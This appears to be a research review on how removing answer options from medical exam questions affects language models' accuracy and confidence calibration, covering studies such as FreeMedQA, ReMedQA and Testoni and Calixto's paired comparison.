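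Smaller models also fell further behind. Each provider's larger model outscored its smaller one by an average of 10.1 percentage points with the options and 13.4 without them. Part of this increase is a ceiling effect, because scores near 90% leave little room for a lead. The gap did not widen when the researchers compared odds instead of percentage points.

#### Did medical training make the loss worse?

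The two MedGemma models lost the most accuracy. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medically trained models like these rely more on the answer options than general models do.

Shorter reasoning before answering may also partly explain the largest drops in accuracy. The three models that lost the most accuracy are the three whose token use fell by the largest factor. The two MedGemma models used between 1,600 and 1,800 tokens per question with the options shown, but only 180 to 210 without them, including the question. The questions average 82 words, which is over 100 tokens, so these models can have written little more than an answer. The two counts aren't strictly comparable because the higher one includes the options and the PubMedQA abstracts. But Qwen 3.5 9B, which had the third-largest drop in accuracy, also went from about 5,700 tokens per question to about 530.

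Results from Taveekitworachai and colleagues also count against the idea that medical training made these models dependent on answer options. In their tests, which used different instructions and a harder mix of questions, MedGemma 27B scored 49.0% on multiple choice and 47.6% on free text, while MedGemma 4B scored six points higher on free text than on multiple choice. Training that rewards correct choices on multiple-choice questions may still create this dependence. AlphaMed, whose developers trained it this way, fell from 40.5% on multiple choice to 9.5% on free text.

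#### Could every question be answered without its options?

Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the options from all 2,576 questions, including those that depend on the options, such as the ones about the child's molar and gene editing. Some of the 31-point drop therefore reflects questions that nobody could have answered as asked. The drop was larger on MedMCQA (36 points), the source of both of those questions, than on MedQA or MedBullets (28 to 29 points each).

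The published scores don't show how many questions were unanswerable without the options. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 65.9% of the set correctly, so at least about two thirds were answerable, but many of the rest may not have been. All twelve models had the same questions, so the unanswerable ones can't easily explain why some models lost more accuracy than others. MedGemma 4B, for example, lost 16 points more than GPT-5.6 Luna.

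Lucky guesses account for another part of the drop. A model that knew 50.9% of the answers and guessed at random among four options on the rest would score about 63% on the exam, so guessing accounts for about 12 of the 31 points.

These questions would also distort a calibration test. If a model gives a true statement about the molar with 95% confidence but the answer key contains a different true statement, the test counts the model's answer as a confident error.

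#### Rebuilding the question from its options

Exam questions circulate widely online, so a model might pick the right option because it remembers the question. To test this, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the four options and asked it to write the question they belonged to. The judge then decided whether the model's question tested the same thing as the original. Success rates ranged from 9.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 26.8% for Qwen 3.7 Plus.

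A model can reconstruct a question from its answer options without having seen the question before. Anyone with medical training who saw the options shingles, miliaria crystallina, bullous pemphigoid and a drug reaction would guess that the question describes a blistering rash. The researchers had another language model inspect 120 accepted reconstructions in two independent passes. In both passes, it rated 107 as inferable from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and it found none that contained a distinctive detail of the original question. In a separate check, the researchers gave models the first half of a question and asked for the rest. Naming the exam set the question came from didn't bring the completions any closer to the real wording.

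Models were more accurate on the questions they could rebuild than on those they couldn't, both with options (88.4% against 81.0%) and without (62.9% against 48.4%). Easier questions are probably easier both to rebuild and to answer. On the questions models couldn't rebuild, which make up most of the set, removing the options lowered accuracy by 33 points. This is slightly more than the overall drop, so memorised questions seem to explain little of the difference between the formats.

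#### Checking the judge

The judge received the question, the text of the correct option and the model's answer. It accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the correct option word for word and rejected all 482 that repeated a wrong one. For the harder cases, where the answer matched no option word for word, the researchers hired an outside expert to review 50 verdicts, half acceptances and half rejections. The expert agreed with 49 and called one acceptance borderline. In that case, the model had named DNA damage in general, but the correct option specified breaks in both strands.

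Agreement on 49 out of 50 is weaker support than it appears. The expert was a veterinarian and saw the judge's verdict and reasons before rating them, which encourages agreement. The sample is also so small that, even if the expert was right to endorse all 25 rejections, the judge's true rate of wrongful rejection could be as high as 11%. At that rate, wrongful rejections would explain only five or six points of the 31-point drop. This estimate may miss correct answers that differ from the key, because an expert who can see the key may reject them too.

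### FreeMedQA and the masking test

In *It is Too Many Options*, Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) built FreeMedQA, a set of free-response medical questions each paired with its multiple-choice version. They tested humans and three models that are now old: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B. In the March 2025 preprint, removing the options lowered accuracy by an average of 39.4 percentage points for the models and 22.3 points for the humans. The study appeared in a journal that November as *The pitfalls of multiple-choice questions in generative AI and medical education*.

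The human figure shows that much of the loss isn't peculiar to language models. People also find it harder to produce an answer than to recognise one, and they lose the benefit of lucky guesses too. The size of a drop depends partly on the starting score, which may differ between people and models, so the 17-point difference between their drops (39 minus 22) doesn't measure a defect in the models.

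Singh and colleagues then hid more and more of the question while leaving the options in place. With the whole question hidden, GPT-4o picked the right option 37.3% of the time, and the three models averaged 6.7 points above chance. If every question has four options, chance is 25%, and the other two models must have averaged about 4 points above it. Free-response accuracy with the question hidden was close to zero, as expected, because the models had nothing to answer.

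Despite GPT-4o's striking score, the models mostly needed the question and the options together, for instance to rule out diagnoses that didn't fit the case. With the options alone, the advantage over guessing was 6.7 points, which is small next to the 39-point difference between formats.

### Polish exams and ranked lists

The Polish study covers 21 models and includes exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists. On the questions that Lasik and colleagues converted to free text, the best model, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 63.1%. It averaged 75.1% on the full exams in their ordinary multiple-choice format, but those include many questions that weren't converted, so the 12-point difference is only a rough estimate of the effect of removing the options.

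The study's headline drops of 28 and 31 points for the same model come from three other changes, all of which still give the model a list to choose from. One replaced the correct option with "None of the answers is correct", and the other two required the model to select every correct statement or answer. These changes make the exam harder but don't ask the model to produce a diagnosis, so the drops are not evidence about free text.

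Taveekitworachai and colleagues compared multiple choice with two free-text formats, a single short answer and a ranked list of candidates. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.7% on multiple choice, 49.2% with a short answer and 68.5% with a list. A list counts as right if the correct answer appears anywhere on it, so the model gets several attempts, but the lists averaged only 3.4 items. When the correct answer was on the list, its average position was 1.4. The model could therefore still have offered the correct diagnosis as one of a few candidates in many of the cases where its single answer was wrong.

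A short list that includes the correct diagnosis may be nearly as useful to a clinician as the diagnosis alone. A model would then need to give two confidence figures, such as 50% that its first diagnosis is correct and 70% that the correct diagnosis is somewhere on the list.

In 7 of the same study's 15 comparisons, however, free-text accuracy was more than 3 points higher than multiple-choice accuracy. All seven involved small open models. They are weak evidence that small models do better without options, because one involves Qwen2.5-7B, whose 13% score is implausible, and the free-text scores cover only the questions that a language model had judged convertible to free text.

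### Where removing the options made little difference

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven widely used AI systems on real patient cases, most of which included an X-ray or other scan. They chose cases with a feature likely to mislead, such as a second fracture that is easy to miss. Six cases appeared in both multiple-choice and free-text formats, giving 42 pairs of verdicts. In 16 pairs, the system passed in only one format, free text in ten and multiple choice in six. Chance could easily produce that split (p = 0.45).

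One case, on degenerative disease of the neck, had a large influence on this result. All seven systems passed it in free text, but only one did in multiple choice. The result reverses on the other five cases, where the systems passed 7 of 35 attempts with options and 5 of 35 without.

Sharma and colleagues conclude from the 16 changed verdicts that format has a real effect. But they tested each system only once on each version, and they also report that answers vary between runs. Some verdicts would presumably have changed if they had used the same version twice.

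Two features of the test reduced the usual advantage of having options. A system passed a multiple-choice case only if an orthopaedic surgeon also found its reading of the scan and its reasoning sound, so a lucky guess was not enough. Several of the wrong options were mistakes that systems had made in free text, so the options were likely to include the wrong plan a system would reach by misreading the scan.

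*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same accuracy for free-text and multiple-choice answers. The researchers gave models the full records of 183 patients and asked up to 21 set questions about each patient, such as which breast had the tumour or whether the patient had drug treatment before surgery. Llama-3.1-70B answered 95.3% of questions correctly in free text and 95.7% in multiple choice.

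The models wrote out their answers instead of choosing a letter, but the study's free-text prompts still listed the possible answers to keep the terminology uniform. The study therefore shows that writing out an answer lowers accuracy only slightly, but it can't show what happens to accuracy when the options are removed.

An oncologist reviewed the 78 Llama-3.1-70B answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong and found 15 of them correct, so nearly a fifth of the apparent errors were grading errors, even on questions with such short answers. The researchers measured calibration only in multiple choice. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B were both about 95% accurate, but Llama-3.1-70B was underconfident and had an expected calibration error of 0.123, compared with 0.039 for Llama-3.3-70B.

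The kind of task probably explains much of the difference between these two studies and the converted exams. In the Finnish study, the answer was usually written in the record, and there were few possible answers even without a printed list, since a tumour is in the left breast, the right or both. In ClinEdge, the hard part was reading the scan. A system that missed the fracture would plan the wrong treatment with or without a list of options. On a converted exam question, as with the man with the blisters once somebody has written up his history, the facts are all in the text and the model has to find one specific name among thousands of conditions, organisms and drugs. Giving the model four options removes almost all of that search.

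## The same questions in both formats, with confidence measured

Removing the answer options from converted exam questions lowered models' accuracy by 24 to 40 points. Testoni and Calixto (2026) measured confidence as well as accuracy in both formats in *Calibrated?*, a study of whether mentioning a patient's sexual orientation or religion affects a model's accuracy and confidence. To check that their findings didn't depend on multiple choice, they repeated part of the experiment on three models without the options. The unmodified questions from the two runs allow a direct comparison of the formats.

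### How the comparison worked

The questions were 2,364 four-option MedQA items about adult patients. In the multiple-choice run, the models had to reply with only a letter. As in their earlier study, Testoni and Calixto asked every question ten times and shuffled the options each time. They then took the entropy of the ten choices, divided it by log 4 (its maximum for four options) and subtracted the result from 1 to get the model's confidence. Ten identical choices give a confidence of 100%, and a nearly even spread over the four options gives a confidence close to zero.

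For the free-text run, GPT-5-mini reworded the final sentence of each question so that it no longer referred to a list of options. It also sorted the ten answers into groups by clinical meaning, then graded one answer from each group and applied that grade to the rest of the group. An intensive care clinician graded 82 answers by the same written rules and agreed with GPT-5-mini on 89% of them.

Both jobs require medical knowledge. One question describes a 75-year-old woman with high blood pressure and breathlessness, and asks what has changed in her heart muscle. One option is "ventricular hypertrophy with sarcomeres duplicated in parallel". A model answering in its own words would more likely write "concentric hypertrophy", and GPT-5-mini has to recognise that this describes the same change.

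Testoni and Calixto don't state how many questions the free-text run included, but the reported accuracies suggest it was all 2,364. Qwen3-30B's free-text accuracy of 50.47% corresponds to 1,193 right answers out of 2,364, and GPT-5.1's 69.25% corresponds to 1,637. Both models' results on the modified questions also correspond to whole numbers out of 2,364. Llama-3.1-8B's results don't quite fit, perhaps because a few of its answers were unusable. If the run covered every question, it included some that nobody could answer without seeing the options.

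### Accuracy fell and confidence mostly didn't

The overconfidence gaps and the last column of this table are calculations from the published figures.

| Model | Format | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap in points | Brier score | Brier score from always stating average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Options | 57.6% | 60.0% | 2 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| | Free text | 37.1% | 70.8% | 34 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
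| Qwen3-30B | Options | 73.4% | 83.2% | 10 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| | Free text | 50.5% | 87.9% | 37 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.1 | Options | 89.2% | 92.7% | 3 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| | Free text | 69.3% | 90.2% | 21 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

All three models lost between 20 and 23 points of accuracy. GPT-5.1's confidence fell by less than 3 points, while Qwen's rose by 5 and Llama's by 11.

The last column gives an easy baseline, the Brier score of $p(1-p)$ that a model would get by reporting its average accuracy $p$ as its confidence on every question. All three models beat this baseline when given the answer options, but without the options they would have scored better by reporting $p$ every time.

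This comparison is inexact because the accuracy figures come from one answer picked at random out of the ten, while the Brier scores depend on whether the most common answer was right, which is probably true a little more often. The difference doesn't matter for Llama and Qwen in free text, because $p(1-p)$ can't exceed 0.25 at any accuracy. GPT-5.1 would match its bar in free text only if its most common answers were right about 60% of the time, well below its single-answer accuracy. But its advantage with the options would disappear if its most common answers were right about 92% of the time instead of 89%.

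Llama's 2-point gap with the options understates its miscalibration, since its ECE in that format was 0.17, compared with 0.15 for Qwen and 0.06 for GPT-5.1. Either its overconfidence on some questions cancelled out its underconfidence on others, or its most common answers were much more accurate than its single ones. GPT-5.1 is the clearer example, because it was well calibrated on the exam by both measures but 21 points overconfident in free text.

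The ranking of the models also changed. Qwen had a better Brier score than Llama with the options but a worse one without them, even though it was still 13 points more accurate without them. Qwen's ten answers agreed with one another more often than Llama's, including when they were wrong. Three models are too few to show whether exam calibration usually predicts which model is best calibrated on free text, but a hospital choosing between these two on their exam results would have picked the one with the worse Brier score on free text.

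#### Did confidence still rank the answers?

When the questions included answer options, AUROC was 0.83 for Llama, 0.76 for Qwen and 0.80 for GPT-5.1. Testoni and Calixto don't report AUROC for free text, but the Brier scores provide some indirect evidence.

If each model had reported its mean free-text confidence on every question, the Brier scores would have been 0.35 for Llama, 0.39 for Qwen and 0.26 for GPT-5.1. The actual scores were slightly better, at 0.32, 0.38 and 0.24. Random variation around the mean would have made the scores worse, so the models must have tended to be more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

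The same calculation gives a larger improvement for every model when the answer options are shown, which suggests that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well in free text. But the differences are small, and the two ways of counting accuracy could explain much of them, especially for Qwen.

#### The effect the study was designed to find

Adding the sentence "The patient identifies as homosexual" lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by 1.4 points with answer options and by 3.8 points without them. Its Brier score worsened by about 6% in one format and 5% in the other. In one free-text case, the added sentence changed GPT-5.1's explanation for a patient's kidney failure from cirrhosis, which was correct, to HIV, which nothing in the case supported, and the model's confidence stayed high.

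For the other two models, the effect on calibration didn't clearly carry over to free text. Their Brier scores got 5% and 6% worse with the answer options, but in free text Llama's improved by 3% and Qwen's got only 1% worse. All these changes are much smaller than the effect of the format, which more than tripled GPT-5.1's Brier score.

### Could the entropy scale explain it?

Dividing by log 4 makes sense when there are four options. In free text, ten answers can fall into as many as ten groups, so a researcher might reasonably divide by log 10 instead. Testoni and Calixto give the log 4 formula for multiple choice but don't state which divisor they used for free text. The choice has a large effect, as this table shows.

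| How ten answers split into groups | Share of the largest group | Confidence using log 4 | Confidence using log 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 and 1 | 90% | 77% | 86% |
| 7 and 3 | 70% | 56% | 73% |
| 5 and 5 | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 4, 3 and 3 | 40% | 21% | 53% |

If the free-text figures do use log 10, a model could look more confident without the options even though its answers were no more consistent. Using log 4 instead would multiply the distance between each confidence figure and 100% by 1.66, and the same applies to the averages. Mean free-text confidence would then be 52% for Llama, 80% for Qwen and 84% for GPT-5.1, and the gaps would be 14, 29 and 14 points.

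So in the worst case, the scale accounts for well over half of the increase in Llama's gap, about a third of GPT-5.1's and somewhat less of Qwen's. It could also explain the odd finding that two models became more confident. On the log 4 scale, all three became less confident without the options, by 3 to 9 points, but their accuracy fell much more.

Shuffling the options may also have contributed. If a model tends to choose options in a particular position, shuffling lowers its measured confidence on multiple-choice questions but not on free-text ones, which have no options to shuffle.

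Using the share of answers in the largest group as the confidence avoids the problem with the divisor, because five answers out of ten is 50% in either format. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) measures confidence this way in two versions. The simpler version uses the same answers to choose the largest group and to measure its share. This tends to overstate the share, because chance helps decide which group is largest. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the more common one makes up about 62% of ten samples on average. The second version chooses the answer from one set of samples and measures its share in another.

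### Could the judge explain it?

The judge and the clinician disagreed on about 11% of the 82 answers. If every disagreement was a right answer that the judge had rejected, and this happened equally often for all three models, their true free-text accuracy would be 11 points higher and their gaps would be 23, 26 and 10 points instead of 34, 37 and 21. Each gap would still be larger than it was with the options, although GPT-5.1's would be larger by only about 6 points.

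Judge errors and a change of entropy scale could also have occurred together. In the worst case for both, the free-text gaps shrink to about 3 points for Llama, 18 for Qwen and 3 for GPT-5.1, and only Qwen's is still clearly larger than its multiple-choice gap.

That combination isn't very likely, because the judge's instructions were lenient. The judge had to accept "third-generation cephalosporin" when the reference answer was the specific drug ceftriaxone, and to accept a reply that listed the right answer alongside other acceptable possibilities. Such rules seem more likely to let wrong answers through than to reject right ones, in which case the true gaps would be larger than the published ones. The clinician followed the same rules, so the clinician's agreement doesn't show whether the rules were too lenient.

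Testoni and Calixto mention a risk in the other direction, that the judge rejected clinically reasonable answers because they differed from the exam's key.

### Could harder questions explain it?

Models tend to be more overconfident on harder questions even when the format stays the same. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports this pattern in a test that gave eleven models a person's sex and a minimum age, and asked them to guess the age at death. The models also gave the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supplied the true probability.

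With a margin of 20 years, the models' average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%, so they were underconfident. With the harder margin of one year, their confidence fell to 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%, so they were overconfident. The researchers explain this by treating confidence as a noisy signal of accuracy. Difficulty affects accuracy directly and confidence only partly, so confidence ends up too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, as it does in people.

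The researchers also estimated that making the task 10 points harder added, on average, about 7 points of overconfidence for the six models without extended reasoning and fewer than 2 for the five reasoning models. The first figure is the closer match for the three models Testoni and Calixto ran in both formats, because all three answered without extended reasoning.

At that rate, a fall in accuracy of 20 to 23 points would add roughly 15 to 17 points of overconfidence. Difficulty alone could therefore explain nearly all of GPT-5.1's 17-point increase in overconfidence, and around half of Llama's 31-point increase and Qwen's 28-point increase. Llama-3.1-8B was also one of the eleven models in the life-expectancy test, where its overconfidence grew faster than average, by about 9 points for every 10-point fall in accuracy. That rate would explain 19 of its 31 points. These estimates are rough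 because the life-expectancy test used stated confidence and the medical one used agreement between repeated answers.

Some evidence suggests that low accuracy isn't the whole explanation. Testoni and Calixto tested nine models on multiple-choice questions, including several small models that got only 56% to 58% right. The largest gap was 18 points, for Qwen3-4B. All three free-text gaps are larger, even that of GPT-5.1, which was right 69% of the time in free text. But this compares weak models on ordinary questions with strong models on hard ones. A better test would give each model multiple-choice questions hard enough to lower its accuracy to its free-text level, and then compare the gaps.

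Whether the format or the difficulty causes the overconfidence matters little to a hospital using these confidence figures, since the errors reach its patients either way. But the cause affects what an exam can predict. A sufficiently hard exam might give a fair idea of how overconfident a model will be in free text if difficulty is responsible, but no multiple-choice exam will if the cause is the missing options.

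### Could the change of prompt explain it?

The free-text run also dropped the instruction to output only a letter, which would have prevented free-text answers. That instruction had caused problems for Llama-3.1-8B in the multiple-choice run. On 9% of the questions, fewer than half of its ten replies contained a letter that a program could extract. GPT-5.1 had no such questions.

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows how much the prompt can change a model's measured confidence. Kim and Kang took answers that five small open models had given to free-text questions from four general tests. They measured each answer's token probability after different prompts, keeping the answer and its grade fixed. The average was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a short guess and a probability. The same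 models therefore looked underconfident after the bare question and overconfident after the original prompt.

The ranking of the answers also improved. AUROC rose from 0.57 with the bare question to 0.76 with the original prompt, and it rose in all 20 combinations of model and test. Most of the improvement came from asking for a short guess. Also asking for a probability hardly affected the ranking.

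Kim and Kang repeated the experiment with answer options on two of the tests. Changing the prompt moved ECE by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.29 in free text. Much of this apparent difference between the formats came from the instructions. Both multiple-choice prompts asked for a short answer, and when both free-text prompts did too, the average change in free text was 0.11.

Their results for stated confidence suggest a problem specific to free text. A model can phrase the same diagnosis differently each time, and its stated confidence may change with the phrasing, whereas a multiple-choice exam fixes the wording of each option. On trivia questions, the models were 11 points more confident in a right answer written in its standard form than in the same answer under another accepted name. Across all four tests, they were only 6 points more confident in a right answer than in a plausible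 wrong one from another model.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that six open models were more confident in an answer to a general multiple-choice question when it was presented as the model's own earlier reply than when it was presented as something the user had written. The difference averaged 18 points when the models gave a percentage and 27 when they chose a phrase such as "very high".

None of these experiments used semantic entropy, so they can't show how much of the change in the medical comparison came from the prompt. Token probabilities determine how often a model repeats an answer, so wording probably affects semantic entropy too. There is no obvious upper limit on how much of the change wording could explain, unlike with the entropy scale and the judge's errors.

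### Yes/no and open questions about medical images

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 670 yes/no questions and 1,342 open-ended questions about X-rays and other scans. It asked each question at least 20 times and measured confidence as the share of answers that matched the most common one. This measure works the same way for both kinds of question, so it avoids the problem with the entropy scale. The table gives averages over the eight models, calculated from the published results.

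| Question type | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap in points | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 72% | 88% | 16 | 0.61 |
| Open | 47% | 77% | 31 | 0.70 |

The gap between confidence and accuracy was larger on open questions for all eight models. Confidence fell for every model, unlike in the exam comparison, but only by 11 points on average, while accuracy fell by 26.

Here too, a small language model judged the open answers, and it was stricter than a human expert. In a sample weighted towards disputed cases, it accepted 75% of the answers the expert considered right, and 9% of the answers it accepted were wrong. If it made errors at those rates on all the open questions, the models' true accuracy would be about 56% and their average gap about 21 points, still above the 16 points for yes/no questions.

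The main weakness is that the two formats contain different questions. A yes/no question might ask whether a scan shows an abnormality, while an open one might ask which organ it shows, so the comparison can't separate the effect of format from that of subject matter. Guessing also gets half of the yes/no questions right, which helps keep that gap small.

Discrimination (AUROC) was better on open questions for all eight models, even though they were more overconfident on them. One likely reason is that the models' yes/no answers hardly varied. The largest Qwen model gave the same answer 99% of the time on average, which left little variation in confidence to rank its answers by, and its AUROC was 0.52. The open questions may also have varied more in difficulty. Recognising that an image is a CT scan is much easier than naming a disease, and confidence that is merely higher on the easier kind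 of question will still raise AUROC.

Stated confidence followed the same pattern in the three mid-sized models, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their average ECE was 0.24 on yes/no questions and 0.42 on open ones, but all three had a higher AUROC on the open questions. A hospital that took these models' confidence at face value would be worse off with open questions. If it instead set its own cutoff from graded answers, the confidence figures would be somewhat more useful on open questions for deciding which answers to check, but there would be many more wrong answers to catch because the models' accuracy was 47%.

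## How answer options shape accuracy and confidence

Models usually lose much more accuracy than confidence when researchers remove the answer options. A list of options can help a model in four ways: it rules out every unlisted answer, it lets the model recognise an answer it couldn't have produced and compare it with others, its wording may give the answer away, and its presence implies that one of the options is right. Most experiments that vary one of these factors and measure confidence use general-knowledge questions. The medical experiments mostly measure only accuracy. The one exception is a test that removed the right answer from the options.

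### Ruling out unlisted answers

Suppose a model reads the history of the man with the blisters. It puts a probability of 0.30 on miliaria crystallina, 0.20 in total on shingles, a drug reaction and bullous pemphigoid, and the other 0.50 on a long tail of other diagnoses. It then sees the first four as answer options. The 0.50 drops out, and the rest has to add up to 1:

$$P(\text{miliaria}\mid\text{list})=\frac{0.30}{0.30+0.20}=0.60$$

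Adding the list of answer options should double the model's confidence, and removing it should halve that confidence again, although the list adds no information about the patient. A calibrated model's mean confidence equals its accuracy in both formats, so removing the options should lower confidence and accuracy by the same number of points. In Testoni and Calixto's paired test, removing them lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by 20 points and its confidence by less than 3.

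How far confidence should fall depends on the question. In this invented example, the list always includes the leading diagnosis, and many unlisted diagnoses each have a small probability.

| Question | Leading diagnosis | Three distractors | Unlisted diagnoses | Confidence with the list | Confidence without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 60% | 30% |
| B | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 60% | 57% |
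| C | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 70% | 28% |

Questions A and B have the same confidence on the exam but differ by 27 points in free text. Question C has the highest confidence with the answer list and the lowest without it. So even a perfectly calibrated model can rank its answers differently in the two formats, and you can't tell from its exam confidence how much probability it gave to unlisted diagnoses.

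The calculation assumes that the distractors are drawn at random. Examiners choose plausible ones, so the model's top diagnosis may well be listed even when it is wrong, which makes its presence weaker evidence that it is correct. If it appeared on every list regardless of the right answer, its probability should stay at 0.30. Real exams presumably fall between random selection and this extreme. Whatever the correct probability, a calibrated model's average confidence must still match its accuracy.

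*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) tested models on general facts, with up to 60 possible answers per question. Average confidence and accuracy both fell as the list of answers grew. Confidence fell faster, which improved calibration until the list had 15 to 20 answers. This doesn't show that models would be better calibrated with no list, because even a list of 60 contains the right answer, and the model only has to compare the answers given. The paired medical tests found that calibration was worse without a list.

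#### When the figures don't add up to 100%

The calculation also assumes that the model's confidence in competing answers adds up to 100%, but stated confidence often doesn't. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) give the example of a model that has little information about when the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born. Asked about 1980 and 1990 separately, it might state 60% confidence in each. They call this suggestibility, meaning that a model becomes more confident in a claim it has little information about just because the claim appears in the prompt.

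Researchers used P(True) to measure Qwen3-8B's confidence in ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, then added up the scores for each question after adjusting for duplicates. The total often exceeded 100%, and it was higher on average for questions the model had answered wrongly. The answer the model was most likely to write was also its highest-rated answer on only 592 of the questions.

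Their remedy gives a free-text question something like a list of options. The model writes its own distractors and rates its confidence in each one separately, and the researchers divide its confidence in the original answer by the total. They then average the result with a measure of how consistent the model's sampled answers are. Compared with the best alternative method, this lowered ECE by an average of 0.077 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and by 0.092 on SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions. However, a diagnosis that the model can't generate as a distractor can't lower its confidence.

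*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested five mid-sized models on general questions without answer options and found that average token probability reflected an answer's fluency more than its correctness. Stated confidence was better calibrated. Bentegeac and colleagues found that token probability was the better measure on medical multiple-choice questions, so the best method for an exam may not be the best for free text.

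### Recognising and comparing answers

A doctor who can't recall a disease's name may still recognise it on a list. Seeing the other names could also make the doctor less sure, since psychologists have found that considering alternatives reduces people's overconfidence. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested whether alternatives have the same effect on language models.

Nine models answered general-knowledge questions from SimpleQA, TriviaQA and the intermediate-difficulty FaVIQ, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. They answered each question once in free text and once with the right answer listed alongside three distractors. GPT-4o-mini wrote the distractors and graded the answers. The table shows selected results.

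| Question set | Model | Accuracy, free text | Accuracy, options | ECE, free text | ECE, options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 35.1% | 73.4% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% | 47.4% | 0.750 | 0.320 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 4.8% | 44.0% | 0.810 | 0.361 |
| FaVIQ | GPT-4o | 56.2% | 81.4% | 0.315 | 0.036 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 30.9% | 58.5% | 0.587 | 0.282 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4o | 89.7% | 95.6% | 0.071 | 0.083 |
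| | GPT-4-turbo | 90.4% | 95.4% | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 67.4% | 78.9% | 0.221 | 0.113 |

Every model was more accurate on every question set when given answer options. Expected calibration error (ECE) improved in 25 of the 27 comparisons, all except GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo on TriviaQA. Small models became much more accurate on SimpleQA but remained badly overconfident, while GPT-4o became almost perfectly calibrated.

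Showing the models the answer options improved ECE by raising accuracy, while confidence hardly changed. On SimpleQA, the nine models averaged 12% accuracy with an ECE of 0.70 in free text, and 53% with an ECE of 0.27 when they saw the options. Mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE if a model is overconfident at every level, and is lower otherwise. The models' mean confidence was therefore about 82% without the options and 80% with them. Either the list didn't affect the models' stated confidence, or ruling out unlisted answers raised it about as much as considering alternatives lowered it.

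The prompt may also have kept confidence steady. Its free-text version included sample answers to easy factual questions, with confidence between 81 and 91. A model that copied those figures would look very overconfident on SimpleQA and slightly underconfident on an easy test.

This could explain the two exceptions better than Chhikara's suggestion that the options made the models too confident on easy questions. GPT-4o got only 4.4% of TriviaQA wrong with the options, so nearly half of its ECE of 0.083 must come from confidence that was too low, as with o3 on the orthopaedic exam. If GPT-4o reported about 90% confidence in both formats, its ECE would have risen simply because its accuracy did.

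#### How much of the gain is recognition?

A model that knew 12% of the SimpleQA answers and guessed at random on the rest would score 34% with four options. The models averaged 53%, so recognition, elimination and any clues in the distractors added about 19 points beyond guessing. With options, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 29% to 83% on questions about people, but only from 30% to 62% on questions about numbers, presumably because familiar names are easier to recognize than familiar numbers. The same may be true of diagnoses and drugs, which are also names, but these questions weren't medical.

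The answer options also led models to wrong answers on some questions. Of the 176 TriviaQA questions that Llama-3.1-8B got right in only one format, it answered 57 correctly in free text but incorrectly with the options.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports the reverse pattern for calibration, with models overconfident on multiple-choice questions and somewhat underconfident on short-answer ones. Easy short-answer questions alone could produce this result, so it doesn't show that removing answer options makes a model less confident.

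#### Medical questions and a more generous judge

On medical questions, *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller loss of accuracy than the 31 points Nananukul and Kejriwal reported. It tested 11 models on questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical subjects of MMLU, a general exam collection, with and without the options. GPT-5-mini scored about 90% with the options and 86% without them. Some small models did better in free text. Llama3-Med42-8B, for example, rose from about 65% to 72%.

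Grading may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Nananukul and Kejriwal's judge compared each answer with the correct option. In *ReMedQA*, the judge was given all four options and chose the one that matched the model's answer. If a model wrote only "DNA damage" and one option was a specific kind of DNA damage, this judge could match them because no other option was close. The judge would then be ruling out unlisted answers that the model had not ruled out itself. People who checked 300 of the matches agreed with 95.5% of them, which shows that the matches were sensible but not that the original answers were specific enough for a clinician.

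Cocchieri and colleagues filtered out questions that a language model classified as impossible to convert. This removed only 14 of the 1,273 MedQA questions but about a quarter of MedMCQA, where the filtering may have mattered more.

### Clues in the options

Cocchieri and colleagues also hid the question and showed three models only the options. Random guessing would score 25%. On MedQA, GPT-5-mini scored 44%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B scored 39% each. On the MMLU medical subjects, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash both scored about 52%, the only scores above 50%. GPT-4o scored 37% in the earlier FreeMedQA masking test, which suggests the effect isn't new.

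Cocchieri and colleagues suggest that the models used shared words, differences in style and the position of the right answer as clues. Medical knowledge can also help, because it sometimes lets a model work out roughly what the question was, as in the question-rebuilding test.

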